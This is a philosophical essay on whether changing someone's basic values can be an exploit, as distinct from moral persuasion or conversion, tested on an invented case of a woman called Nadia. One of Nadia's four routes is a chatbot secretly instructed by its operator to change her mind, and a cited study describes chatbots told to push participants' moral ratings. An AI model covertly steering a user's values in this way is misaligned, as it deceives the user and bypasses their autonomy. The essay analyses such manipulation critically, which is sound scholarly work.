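# Exploiting value judgments, moral persuasion and conversion: whether there is a difference

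## Why value judgments make exploits hard to define

Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor honest persuasion. People usually think it is wrong, although philosophers dispute its exact definition. The clearest cases concern facts, as when a swindler gets someone to believe something false and the victim discovers the trick by learning the truth. But influence can also change what a person values. Someone who used to enjoy hunting may come to find it cruel, or someone raised in one church may leave it for another. Such a change can come from moral persuasion, an open attempt to change values by argument, example, story or appeal to feeling. It can be part of a conversion, a deep and broad change of values and outlook, religious or political, that often brings a new community with it. Or it can come from an exploit, an input that changes a person's judgment through a weakness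 in how they judge rather than by giving good grounds. When a value changes, it is hard to say what separates an exploit from moral persuasion or conversion.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. It defines manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. The report calls this distinction contentious in practice, because researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Value judgments, which concern what is good, right or worth doing rather than matters of fact, make the disagreement harder to settle because they remove the usual evidence of a trick.

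### Exploits of factual judgment

Suppose a man shows a buyer a forged deed to a house, and she pays him because she believes he owns it. The land registry lists another owner. We can distinguish what she believes, what is true, and the forged deed that misled her, so we can see that something went wrong without a theory of good reasoning.

Researchers in machine learning have made this structure exact. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example photographs into cats and dogs. An attacker can alter a photograph slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines the term with two functions. The function h is the classifier under attack. The function g is the "ground truth", which gives the correct class of every input, or 0 if the input belongs to no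 relevant class. An input x′ is an adversarial example to x, with perturbation δ, if and only if

- x′ lies within distance δ of x;
- g(x′) = g(x), and this class is not 0;
- h(x) = g(x), but h(x′) ≠ g(x′).

The alteration is small and doesn't change the right answer, but the classifier gets the original right and the altered version wrong.

The definition then depends on where g comes from. The book interprets g as how a human would classify the data. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) uses an "oracle", often a group of human annotators, to generate the true labels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) treats the dependence on an oracle as a difficulty because it hampers automatic search for such inputs. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow, who coined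 the term "adversarial example", defines the truth by "some absolute standard of correct behavior" rather than by human perception. Human labellers may be the best available approximation to that standard, but optical illusions can fool them too.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) set out to fool people with altered pictures. They altered the pictures so that a set of ten image classifiers would mistake a cat for a dog, or a spider for a snake, and showed them to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. The alterations influenced people's answers. The researchers point out that if they had defined adversarial examples as inputs on which a judge departs from human judgment, adversarial examples for humans would be impossible by definition. They compare the task to deciding whether a number is prime, which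 people in a hurry do badly even though there is a correct answer. As a stand-in for the correct answer, they used the label people had given the unaltered picture, and they kept the alterations small enough that a viewer with unlimited time would still give that label.

### The argument that basic values cannot be exploited

If a person takes the place of the classifier, h represents her judgments about what is good or right. If g is also defined as whatever she judges good or right, then g and h are the same function, and the last condition of the definition becomes h(x′) ≠ h(x′), which no input can meet. An attacker could then reverse her values without ever causing her to make a wrong judgment.

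This reasoning applies most plainly to basic values, the things a person values for their own sake and not because of a further belief about what they lead to. It amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. An exploit induces error.
2. Error needs a standard that is independent of the judge's attitudes.
3. Basic values have no such standard.

It follows that nobody can exploit a person's basic values. One can only change them.

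The conclusion still allows other complaints. Someone who changes a woman's values by locking her in a room has wronged her, and someone who lies to her while doing so has deceived her about a fact. The argument rules out only the complaint that he tricked her into the value itself, as the forger tricked the buyer into her belief. This is a drawback, because many people want to make that complaint about cults and propaganda.

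### Nadia, an illustration

An invented case helps to test it. Nadia eats meat without giving it any thought. A month later, she thinks eating meat is wrong. Here are four versions of that month.

- A friend argues with her. Nadia would never let anyone treat her dog as farms treat pigs, and she can name no difference between the animals that would justify it.
- She watches a film shot inside a slaughterhouse.
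- She spends a week at an isolating retreat, with no phone and little sleep, among people who all hold the view already.
- She talks with a chatbot whose operator has instructed it to change her mind. She does not know about the instruction.

In the mirror case, Nadia begins by caring about animals, and the same routes lead her to stop. The friend argues that only creatures with plans for their lives have a moral claim on her. The film follows a family of herders and presents slaughter as an ordinary part of a good life. The people at the retreat regard pity for animals as weakness, and the operator reverses the chatbot's instruction.

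Most readers will probably be less troubled by the friend than by the retreat. The mirror case tests whether they still feel that way when they dislike the result. Someone who calls the retreat an exploit only when Nadia comes home indifferent to animals is objecting to her new values, and the word "exploit" adds nothing to that objection.

### What one can check

Much of Nadia's change can be checked against the facts. A derived value is a value a person holds because of a factual belief and a more basic value. Suppose that after the film she thinks it is wrong to buy pork from her usual shop, and gives these reasons: the farms that supply it keep sows in stalls too narrow to turn round in; sows suffer in such stalls; fewer sows will live that way if people stop buying the pork; and it is bad to make animals suffer for the sake of a taste.

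An inspector can visit the farms, and an economist can estimate what happens to the herd when demand falls. Animal scientists can look for signs of distress, although it is harder to know how much those signs reveal about what a sow feels. If the film-maker filmed at farms unconnected to the shop and let viewers think otherwise, he deceived Nadia just as the forger deceived the buyer, and her objection to this shop's pork loses its support. In the mirror case, a chatbot that tells her pigs feel no pain has also made a claim that evidence can bear on.

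That leaves the judgment that it is bad to make animals suffer for the sake of a taste. Facts about farms don't entail it without a value premise. A rough way to test whether a judgment is basic is to suppose each of Nadia's factual beliefs false in turn and see whether she would still hold it. If she would drop it, it was derived. If it survives every correction anyone can think of, it is probably basic, though a fact no one has raised might still change her mind.

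This uncertainty bears on an old dispute about whether values are open to reasoned discussion. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, attacks the economist Lionel Robbins's view that "there is no room for argument" about values, and credits the economist Amartya Sen with a powerful case against it. There is plainly room for argument about derived values. And since people seldom know which of their values are basic, they have reason to keep arguing in cases where Robbins would have seen no room for it.

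Checking facts still only partly protects Nadia. Bengio and colleagues mention training AI models to produce true outputs as one possible safeguard against manipulation. That would spare her the false claim about pigs and pain, but it would do little to stop a chatbot from influencing the rest of her judgment with true statements chosen for their effect on her.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to Nadia's conversations with the chatbot, in both directions. Fifty-three participants in Hong Kong rated eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four scenes, the researchers had instructed it to push participants towards leniency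 if their rating was above 5 and towards strictness if it was below. Among the 26 participants in the analysis of pushes towards strictness, the mean rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. Among the 47 in the main analysis of pushes towards leniency, it fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and was 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the other four scenes showed no significant change.

The study's design leaves some doubt about what changed people's ratings. The chatbot pushed people towards the middle of the scale in both cases, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time, though the researchers report that further analyses rule this out. The control conversations were about topics such as cats and dogs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's push from the effect of discussing the scene for five minutes.

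The ratings in Teng and colleagues' study show that judgments changed, but not that they got worse, because the study has no correct rating to compare them with. Teng and colleagues write of a vulnerability to the manipulation of foundational moral values, but the ratings don't show that a basic value changed either. A participant who came to imagine that the relative was the only candidate for the job may have changed her rating because she now pictured the facts differently.

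### Denying that exploits need error

One reply to the three-premise argument is that an exploit need not lead to error, because the fault lies in the process. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, defines manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments. This definition does not require the resulting judgment to be wrong. The principles for an AI system's conduct in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also restrict the means of influence. They allow evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument, and rule out exploiting psychological weaknesses.

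Factual cases give this reply some support. Suppose the man with the forged deed does own the house, and forged the deed because he had lost the original. The buyer's belief is true, but he has still tricked her. Goodfellow similarly allows that an input to a machine can be an adversarial example without causing a mistake, as long as the attacker intends it to cause one. But intention doesn't settle Nadia's case, because the people at the retreat may sincerely think her new view is correct, in which case they don't intend her to make a mistake.

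The harder problem is defining "weakness". A habit of guessing close to the first number one hears is a weakness because it produces bad estimates, which one can count. One can't count errors in basic values until someone supplies a standard of error, and this reply was meant to work without one. Nadia's distress at the film could be a weakness, or it could be how she notices something that matters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* permits demonstration and forbids emotional manipulation, and a slaughterhouse film could count as either.

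Evolutionary debunking arguments face a similar problem. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* describes them as arguments that the way natural selection shaped at least some of our values shows those values to be epistemically defective. If a value can be discredited because it came from natural selection, it might also be discredited because it came from a week without sleep. But "epistemically defective" most naturally means badly placed to track the truth, which again assumes that there is a truth to track. A defender of the reply needs norms for how values are formed that don't depend on which values are correct. Accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, or as making a person fall short of a norm, are attempts to provide such norms.

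### Taking the standard from the person's own values

Another reply is that exploits do induce error, but the standard for error need not be independent of the judge. A person's judgment can be mistaken by the standard of her own values, much as her hurried answer about a picture can be mistaken by the standard of the answer she would give with more time.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) build this idea into their definitions in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude. They judge beliefs by accuracy, and value judgments by whether they are authentic to the person's own values, meaning lasting principles and not passing preferences. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might distort the facts by leading this person to think that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species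 live there. Or the person might have the facts right but, under pressure they do not notice, adopt the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. They add "or vice versa", so the test applies in both directions, as the mirror case requires.

This works better when a momentary judgment departs from settled values than when the settled values themselves change. Nadia's new judgment is inauthentic by her old values but authentic by her new ones. If only the old values count, every deep change is a corruption, including those for which people are later grateful. If the new ones count, any change that goes deep enough passes the test, including the one at the retreat. One repair is to ask what an idealised Nadia, with full information, clear thinking and vivid imagination, would want. It can also be hard to find out what a person's values are. Sharma and colleagues mostly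 measured the potential for distortion, partly because conversations often do not reveal users' values directly.

### Moral realism and its rivals

The last premise, that basic values have no independent standard, is a claim in metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are and whether they can be true. Moral realists deny it. They hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes are. If realism is correct and eating meat is wrong, Nadia's change of mind brought her closer to the truth and the mirror change took her away from it. Anti-realism is the denial of realism, and it includes several positions:

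- Expressivists hold that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and does not describe a fact.
- Constructivists hold that there are moral truths, and that the attitudes or reasoning of beings who value things make them true.
- Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of a person or a society.
- Error theorists hold that people who make moral claims mean to describe facts independent of anyone's attitudes, that there are no such facts, and that the claims are therefore false.

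Anti-realists need not accept the whole argument. A relativist who judges Nadia by her society's code has a standard independent of her own attitudes, though not of everyone's. A constructivist can say that moral error never required an independent standard. If all moral claims are false, as error theory holds, Nadia was in error both before and after the retreat, so error cannot be used to identify the exploit.

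Moral realism can give surprising verdicts. If exploits induce error and eating meat is wrong, then the sleepless retreat that convinced Nadia of this was not an exploit, because it led her to a truth, while the same retreat in the mirror case may well have been one. A realist who finds this odd has to look at the process as well. Even if realism is true, there is no registry of moral facts like the one where the house buyer could look up the owner, so Nadia and a critic of the retreat may each cite the moral facts against the other.

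The dispute matters to anyone who wants to regulate influence on values. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some changes of values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should not cause the illegitimate ones or prevent the legitimate ones. A ban on exploiting basic values would forbid nothing if the three-premise argument is sound. But if every deep change counts as an exploit, a chatbot that obeyed the ban could not give Nadia even her friend's argument about the pig and the dog.

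## Manipulation as influence that bypasses reason

Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong because of what it does to the target's own reasoning. According to the bypassing-reason account, a manipulator goes around someone's reasoning instead of appealing to it, as an honest persuader would. This account seems well suited to changes of value because it concerns how an influence works and leaves open which values the person ends up with. But it is difficult to say what counts as going around someone's reasoning.

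The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sets out the main versions. In its running example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. He might nag her, charm her, make her feel guilty, threaten to sulk, or lead her to doubt her own judgment. People ordinarily call such tactics manipulation, so it counts against an account if it leaves most of them out.

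### Literal bypassing and hidden influence

Taken literally, influence that bypasses reason produces behaviour without any input from deliberation. The usual examples are subliminal messages, hypnosis and conditioning. If the words "Drink Coke" flashed on a screen too briefly for viewers to notice, and this led them to buy the drink, they would have had no chance to consider the message and accept or reject it. These techniques almost certainly work far less well than people imagine, but they show what a complete bypass would be. None of Irving's tactics comes close to one, because Tonya can consider how unpleasant more nagging would be, and she takes her guilt into account when he makes her feel guilty.

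A less demanding version requires only that the target not notice the influence. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that the target of manipulation does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Framing effects fit this definition. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die, and few of them would notice how the wording had affected them.

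But people usually notice guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure. Radim Belohrad proposes that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, yet teenagers who nag for a new phone don't hide that they want one. Gregory Whitfield sets a weaker condition, that manipulators use methods that let them plausibly deny their intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that even this is necessary, since friends who press someone to smoke can succeed even when they can't plausibly deny what they want.

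### Non-rational influence and fitting emotion

Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Preferences and goals include much of what people value, so his description applies to Nadia's change of mind. On one reading, a manipulator brings non-rational influences into someone's deliberation, so guilt trips and nagging count whether or not the target notices them.

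Many kinds of influence that seem harmless also bypass reason. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may give a smoker no new information, yet they don't seem manipulative. A candidate who wears a suit to an interview gives hardly any evidence of how he dresses on other days. The problem is greatest for moral persuasion. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine being on the receiving end, and this often works through feeling more than through facts. One could keep the wide definition and add that manipulation isn't always wrong, but one would then need another account of which cases are wrong.

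A natural repair is to count some emotions as part of reason. Fear is a fitting response to a real danger, so a warning that arouses such fear gives the smoker something he ought to consider. But we then have to say which emotional appeals are acceptable, which is close to the question the account was supposed to answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests, for example, that if Tonya plans to do something seriously immoral, Irving may not be manipulating her by making her feel guilty about it. To apply this, we must already know whether her plan is immoral. Whether Nadia's distress at the slaughterhouse film is fitting or excessive likewise depends on whether animal suffering matters for its own sake, which is the question she is changing her mind about.

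### Using the target's reasoning against her

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that manipulators can depend on their targets' reasoning. In his election case, Jones, a presidential candidate, needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and Scripture, but he quotes the Bible at rallies so that these voters will think he is like them. They conclude that they have a reason to vote for him. Jones has manipulated them, but his plan would fail if they couldn't draw that inference.

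Someone might answer that Jones subverted the voters' reasoning even though he didn't bypass it, because they would probably have decided differently if they had known more about him. Gorin replies that this depends on what reasoning is for. On a narrow view, reasoning helps a person achieve her own ends, given her beliefs and values. On a wider view, it helps her do whatever she has reason to do, whether or not she cares about it yet.

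The two views differ on the case of Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them through, accepts them and kills himself. On the narrow view, nothing went wrong with Jacques's reasoning, but on the wider view something did if he was mistaken about what a life without God is worth. Whether he was mistaken about that is a question about value.

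Even the wider view leaves out some cases. Suppose a candidate called Green cares only about global warming, which she can't win on. She adopts whatever other policies are popular and argues for them persuasively, and they also happen to be the right policies. Voters then choose her for good reasons, but Gorin still thinks she manipulated them, because she chose her platform only to win votes. Readers who don't share his intuition may think her fault was hiding how much the climate mattered to her.

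More recent definitions drop the word "bypass" and instead describe manipulation as damaging a person's response to reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, Jason Hanna (2015) describes at least some manipulation as the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Gorin (2018) later proposed that a manipulator's influence deliberately fails to track reasons. For Massimo Renzo (2025), a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. On this account, the manipulator exploits the target's own capacity to act for reasons.

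If eating meat is wrong, the retreat would pass a test based on error alone. Renzo's definition still gives grounds to fault it if the people at the retreat get her to give up meat for the sake of their approval. She would then be doing what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

All these definitions leave open which reasons count. They might be the reasons a person has in light of her present outlook, or reasons that hold regardless of it, and they might be moral or prudential. In Jacques's case, and whenever someone's basic values are at stake, which reasons count determines whether the influence is manipulation.

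### Whether reasoning can reach a new basic value

When someone derives a value from other values, a manipulator can interfere with that reasoning. If Nadia wants to spare animals pain and a chatbot tells her that pigs feel none, the false claim spoils an inference she could have drawn correctly. But suppose that at the start of the month Nadia has no concern for animals, and nothing else she values bears on how they live. However carefully she thinks about her aims, she won't arrive at concern for pigs, because nothing she starts from leads there. If she comes home from the retreat with that concern, it is hard to say what reasoning anyone bypassed.

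If any change that doesn't come about by reasoning bypasses reason, then every deep change of basic values does, including one that grows out of a long friendship. Alternatively, one could say that influence bypasses a person's reasoning only where reasoning could have produced the change. In that case, if no reasoning leads to a basic value, nobody can bypass Nadia's reasoning by bringing her to hold it.

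How often people are in this position depends on what deliberation can achieve. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. He counted desires, loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional response as motives. Sound deliberation corrects factual mistakes, so a man who wants gin has no reason to drink from a bottle that contains petrol, even if he thinks it is gin. It also uses imagination, and someone who pictures an outcome vividly may gain or lose a desire.

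On this view, Nadia's friend draws her attention to a reason she already has, because her affection for her dog gives the argument a starting point. If she had no such affection, and no other motive the argument could build on, she would have no reason to give up meat. Her critics might call her callous, but they couldn't accuse her of overlooking a reason she has. Williams discusses Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he has reason to join the army, although he hates everything about military life. Moving speeches might persuade Owen to enlist and to agree with his family. Williams argues that this would prove the family right only if Owen changed his mind because he was considering the matter correctly.

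John McDowell's "Might There Be External Reasons?" (1995) disputes the assumption that someone must come to the correct view through deliberation. McDowell accepts that no argument may be able to persuade a person of that view given her current outlook, but denies that she therefore has no reason to act on it. People ordinarily learn to see what matters through their upbringing, and someone whose upbringing failed her may need something like a conversion, which isn't reasoning. The conversion is an improvement because she sees matters correctly afterwards.

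Williams replied that people's failings can give them reasons that a person of perfect judgment would lack. For example, someone who can't stop after one drink has reason to stay away from a party that a temperate person could enjoy. This reply is an objection to inferring Nadia's reasons from what an ideal judge would do, but it doesn't show how she could reason from her old values to her new ones.

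If McDowell is right, bypassing someone's reasoning is not in itself a fault when basic values are at stake. To object to the retreat, a critic must say that Nadia came to see matters wrongly, and the people there will say that she came to see them rightly, so the test is now about results. On Williams's view the test is still about the process, but it applies only where a person's motives offer a starting point. It is also imprecise, since Williams himself allowed that no fixed boundary separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion. The slaughterhouse film, for example, might help Nadia imagine what she already half cared about, or it might convert her.

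Part of the complaint against the retreat holds on either view, whatever the truth about animals. A week of little sleep makes it harder for Nadia to check a claim, remember an objection or notice a conflict with her other values. But her lack of sleep counts against her new value only if she might have resisted that value when rested.

The hosts can't justify using non-rational influence on purpose at the retreat by pointing out that some of it is unavoidable. Everyone does get their first values from an upbringing, without argument. But the Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a packed subway train. Nudges are small changes in how someone presents a choice that steer people towards one option. Passengers on the train can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man to shove a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

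### Kelters's rationalizability requirement

A more permissive approach allows values to change without argument, so long as a reason causes the change. Kelters (2022), in *Understanding the Ethics of Changing Moral Dispositions*, develops this approach with an example. Annie and Bernard both give a tenth of their income to charity and think they should give a fifth. Annie watches accurate news reports about the people her money would help. The reports tell her nothing new, but they arouse her sympathy, and she begins to give a fifth. Bernard listens to a charismatic crowd chanting "yay charity!" and begins to give a fifth too. Kelters stipulates that both methods are equally effective and have equally lasting results. He expects readers to find Bernard's method worse in some way, and he explains this by saying that a reason to give caused Annie's change, whereas the chant contained no such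 reason.

From this he draws a "rationalizability requirement". An influence changes a moral disposition legitimately when it meets two conditions:

- it presents or represents a reason that really does count in favour of the change;
- this content, and nothing else about the influence, causes the change.

The second condition matters for a man who finds that a religion's music is drawing him into its services. One song says how happy he will be if he lives by the religion's teachings. Kelters has him ask whether these words are moving him or only the pleasant sound. Most real influences mix the two, so legitimacy is a matter of degree. Other considerations can also outweigh it. If a cosmic ray struck someone's brain and made her more willing to help a runaway slave, the change would fail the requirement, but one might still be glad of it.

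This approach handles appeals to feeling well, because a reason can influence what people do without first changing what they believe. Kelters imagines Jerry, who is convinced that seat belts never save anyone. Jerry sees a crash in which a belt saves the driver and explains it away, but he still starts to wear his own belt now and then. Kelters criticizes Jerry's stubborn beliefs but not the crash's influence on him. For the same reason, a picture of a smoker's lung would not count as manipulation, and neither would a Golden Rule appeal that makes vivid how much an act will hurt someone.

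The requirement is harder to apply to basic values. Kelters distinguishes a person's moral dispositions, which determine how she acts, from her moral ideals, her view of how she ought to act. He leaves changes of ideals to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Annie and Bernard already agree with their new conduct, whereas Nadia's change is primarily in what she thinks is right. Extending the requirement to cover her would require an account of what counts as a reason to adopt a new basic value.

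Kelters deliberately avoids a theory of what reasons are. The reasons that count are those of the person being influenced. Followers of Williams and McDowell can both accept this while disagreeing about whether Nadia, if she doesn't care, has any reason that the film could show her. Kelters rules out only an error theory about all reasons, on which nothing ever counts in favour of anything. If that theory were true, every influence would fail the requirement, and the friend's argument would be no better than Bernard's chant.

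The reason need not be strong either. Kelters considers a leaflet that correctly states that the Eiffel Tower contains over 7,000 tons of iron. Iron is a nutrient, so this fact may be a tiny reason to eat the tower. If a reader tries to, Kelters blames the reader's overreaction and not the leaflet. That seems right for a leaflet, but less so when the person supplying the weak reason has also kept the reader awake for a week.

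### Nadia's four routes

The table sets out whether each of Nadia's routes bypasses or damages her reasoning on each version, or fails Kelters's requirement.

| Version | Friend's argument | Slaughterhouse film | Retreat | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal bypassing | No | No | No, unless it conditions her | No |
| Hidden influence | No, if the friend is open | No, unless she misses how the editing works on her | Partly | Yes |
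| Non-rational influence | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on what it writes |
| Damage to the response to reasons | No | Only if her distress is out of place | Yes for Hanna; for Renzo, only if the hosts mean her to fall short | Depends on what it writes and on the operator's aim |
| Failure of Kelters's requirement | No | Only so far as something other than the animals' treatment moves her | Yes, so far as tiredness or company moves her | Depends only on what it writes |

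Whether the friend manipulates Nadia also depends on what the friend leaves out. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a persuader who sincerely believes her conclusion and argues for it with good reasons, but withholds a fact that the other person might take as evidence against it, because she fears it will mislead him. If he has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it, the paper calls this rational manipulation and argues that it disrespects his autonomy. Suppose Nadia's friend knows that farmers kill field mice when they harvest grain, but says nothing because he thinks this would mislead her. The argument about the dog and the pig is as good as before, but part of the influence on Nadia is now hidden. This would not be rational manipulation if the friend had merely run out of time, or were a salesman from whom she should expect one side of the story.

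The versions differ most on the chatbot. If manipulation is hidden influence, the secret instruction is enough to make the conversation manipulative, even if the chatbot gives only the friend's argument. Kelters holds that it makes no difference who or what arranges an influence, so the same conversation would meet his requirement. Gorin's example of Green suggests another objection, that an operator who selects sound arguments only because they work, and would have used bad ones just as readily, is manipulating Nadia even though the arguments are good. Telling her about the instruction would remove the first objection but not this one.

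The retreat's influence is less hidden than the chatbot's. Nadia knows that she has no phone and that she is tired, though she may not realise how much this affects her judgment. Anyone who finds the retreat more troubling than the chatbot needs something besides secrecy to explain why. Hanna's definition provides an explanation if the hosts use sleeplessness on purpose and it makes her deliberation worse, but Renzo's does not if the hosts sincerely believe they are helping her respond to her reasons. Kelters would treat the lack of sleep as a change in how Nadia responds to other influences, and would ask whether it makes her more sensitive to reasons or to things that aren't reasons.

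That question has no neutral answer in the mirror case, where the same routes lead Nadia to stop caring about animals. The versions based on literal bypassing, hidden influence and non-rational influence give the same verdicts in both directions, but the others may not. Someone who thinks that animal suffering is a reason, and that contempt for pity is not, will say that the first retreat showed Nadia a reason and the mirror retreat showed her none. Someone who regards pity as a weakness will say the reverse. Kelters reduces this disagreement by requiring only some reason, since opponents of meat can admit that the herders' way of life gives some reason to preserve it. But a person to whom animals' pain counts for nothing will not admit that the slaughterhouse film shows any reason at all.

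## Manipulation as influence that leads a person below a norm

Norm-violation accounts hold that a manipulator tries to make the target's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them, whether or not the influence bypasses her reasoning. A person can reason about everything a manipulator presents and still end up with a false belief, or with anger that the facts don't warrant. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) gave the norm-violation view its best-known form, and much of the later debate is about how to amend it.

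### Ideals for belief, desire and emotion

Noggle compares belief, desire and emotion to three levers, each with an ideal setting. Manipulating someone means trying to move one of her levers away from its ideal setting.

Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend only to those that bear on her situation. A manipulator can therefore mislead her with true but irrelevant statements. An emotion should suit the situation and make its most important features stand out. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food when it is Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant. He is trying to make his wish count for more with her than it should, not to change her beliefs, since she already knew what he wanted.

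The ideal for desires matters most when someone's values change. According to Noggle, desires should "conform to one's beliefs about what there is most reason to do". Conditioning can make desires depart from those beliefs. In one story, students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. If the story is true, he came to want to stand there without believing he had any reason to. Temptation has a similar result, since someone who gives in to it knows what she has most reason to do but wants something else more.

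Noggle judges an influence by whether the influencer means to move a person toward a norm or away from it, not by the technique. Someone might vividly describe starving children so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight. This works through feeling, but Noggle calls it "non-rational counselling", not manipulation. He can therefore count graphic pictures of smokers' lungs as non-manipulative, although they were a problem for the view that all non-rational influence is manipulative.

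### What the ideal for desire lets through

The ideal for desire requires a person's desires to match her own beliefs about reasons, whatever those beliefs are. Suppose the people at the retreat pair every mention of meat with a foul smell, until meat disgusts Nadia although she still sees nothing wrong with eating it. Her aversion conflicts with her judgment, so they have manipulated her. Now suppose they also bring her to believe that she has most reason to give up meat. Her desire and her belief then agree, and she meets the ideal. The more thoroughly someone changes Nadia's values, the fewer grounds this ideal gives for objecting.

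The critic then has to turn to the other ideals. The ideals of true belief and fitting emotion are little help, because applying them depends on whether moral claims can be true and whether animals' suffering matters. The requirement to attend to everything relevant is more useful. A critic does not have to decide whether Nadia's objections were good to show that she was too tired to remember them.

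Noggle's ideal also leads to a different conclusion from Kelters's about Bernard, whom a chanting crowd moved to give as much as he already thought he should. Noggle holds that a psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs is providing therapy. By the same reasoning, the crowd did not manipulate Bernard if it set out to help him live up to his beliefs.

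### Whose ideal counts

People disagree about which facts are relevant to a decision and which emotions a situation calls for. Noggle therefore considers three standards: an objective ideal, the target's own view of what is ideal for her, and the influencer's view of what is ideal for the target. He chooses the influencer's view because it makes manipulation parallel to lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false, whether or not it is. It also means that an influencer can always tell whether he is manipulating someone, so it makes sense to tell him not to manipulate.

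Three cases show how far the standards diverge.

- A missionary sincerely believes that a life without worship is wasted. He arouses awe and guilt in Tom, who at first thinks both feelings misplaced.
- A politician stirs up a crowd's national pride, which he privately considers childish. Like the candidate in Gorin's election case, he shares none of the values he appeals to. The people in the crowd think their pride is fitting.
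- Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father tells her all weekend that this was wrong and that she should give the money back, until she feels so guilty that she does. This case comes from Barnhill, in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. Suppose also that Janice thought taking the money was harmless.

The table sets out whether each influencer manipulates, depending on whose ideal counts.

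| Case | Influencer's ideal | Target's ideal | Objective ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere missionary | No | Yes by Tom's old outlook, no by his new one if he converts | Only if awe and guilt are out of place |
| Cynical politician | Yes | No | Only if the pride is out of place |
| Guilt over a real theft | No | Yes, by Janice's view before she felt guilty | No |

Judging manipulation by the target's own ideals works badly in Janice's case, because anyone without a conscience could then call every appeal to conscience manipulation. Noggle objects that influencers often don't know what their targets consider ideal. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, adds that this standard fails for people whose weaknesses have shaped their ideals. If a submissive person thinks it right to give way to a bully, the bully does nothing wrong by her standard.

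We can use an objective ideal to reach the expected verdict on Janice's father only because we have assumed that embezzlement is wrong. We can't use one to judge the missionary until someone has settled what a human life is for. Barnhill points out that people also disagree about whether a sad film is manipulative, because they disagree about how much sadness the events deserve. Two viewers could agree about everything the slaughterhouse film shows and still disagree about whether it manipulated Nadia. Werner raises a different worry about the objective standard that Jason Hanna defends. If that standard is correct, someone could manipulate a friend by moving her towards an attitude that both of them, after careful reflection, sincerely think ideal.

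Only the influencer's ideal lets us judge all three cases without knowing which values are correct. It also applies in the same way to Nadia's case and the mirror case. Hosts manipulate Nadia by teaching the opposite of what they believe, but not by teaching what they sincerely believe, whether that is pity for animals or contempt for such pity.

Noggle accepts that this standard makes manipulation hard for others to detect. An observer has to know what the influencer believed, what he thought appropriate for the target and what effect he expected to have. Werner reports that Noggle later proposed using the influencer's ideal to judge whether a person is guilty of manipulation, and objective criteria to decide public policy. This may suit a policy on how surgeons describe risks to patients, but officials who wanted to regulate influence on basic values would need objective criteria in the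 area where people dispute them most.

### The sincere fanatic

If the influencer's own ideal is the standard for manipulation, a fanatic who believes everything he preaches may never manipulate anyone. Noggle accepts this conclusion about a racist who stirs up racial fear because he thinks such fear appropriate. He adds that sincere racism can be worse than manipulation, and that we can condemn the racist for his beliefs.

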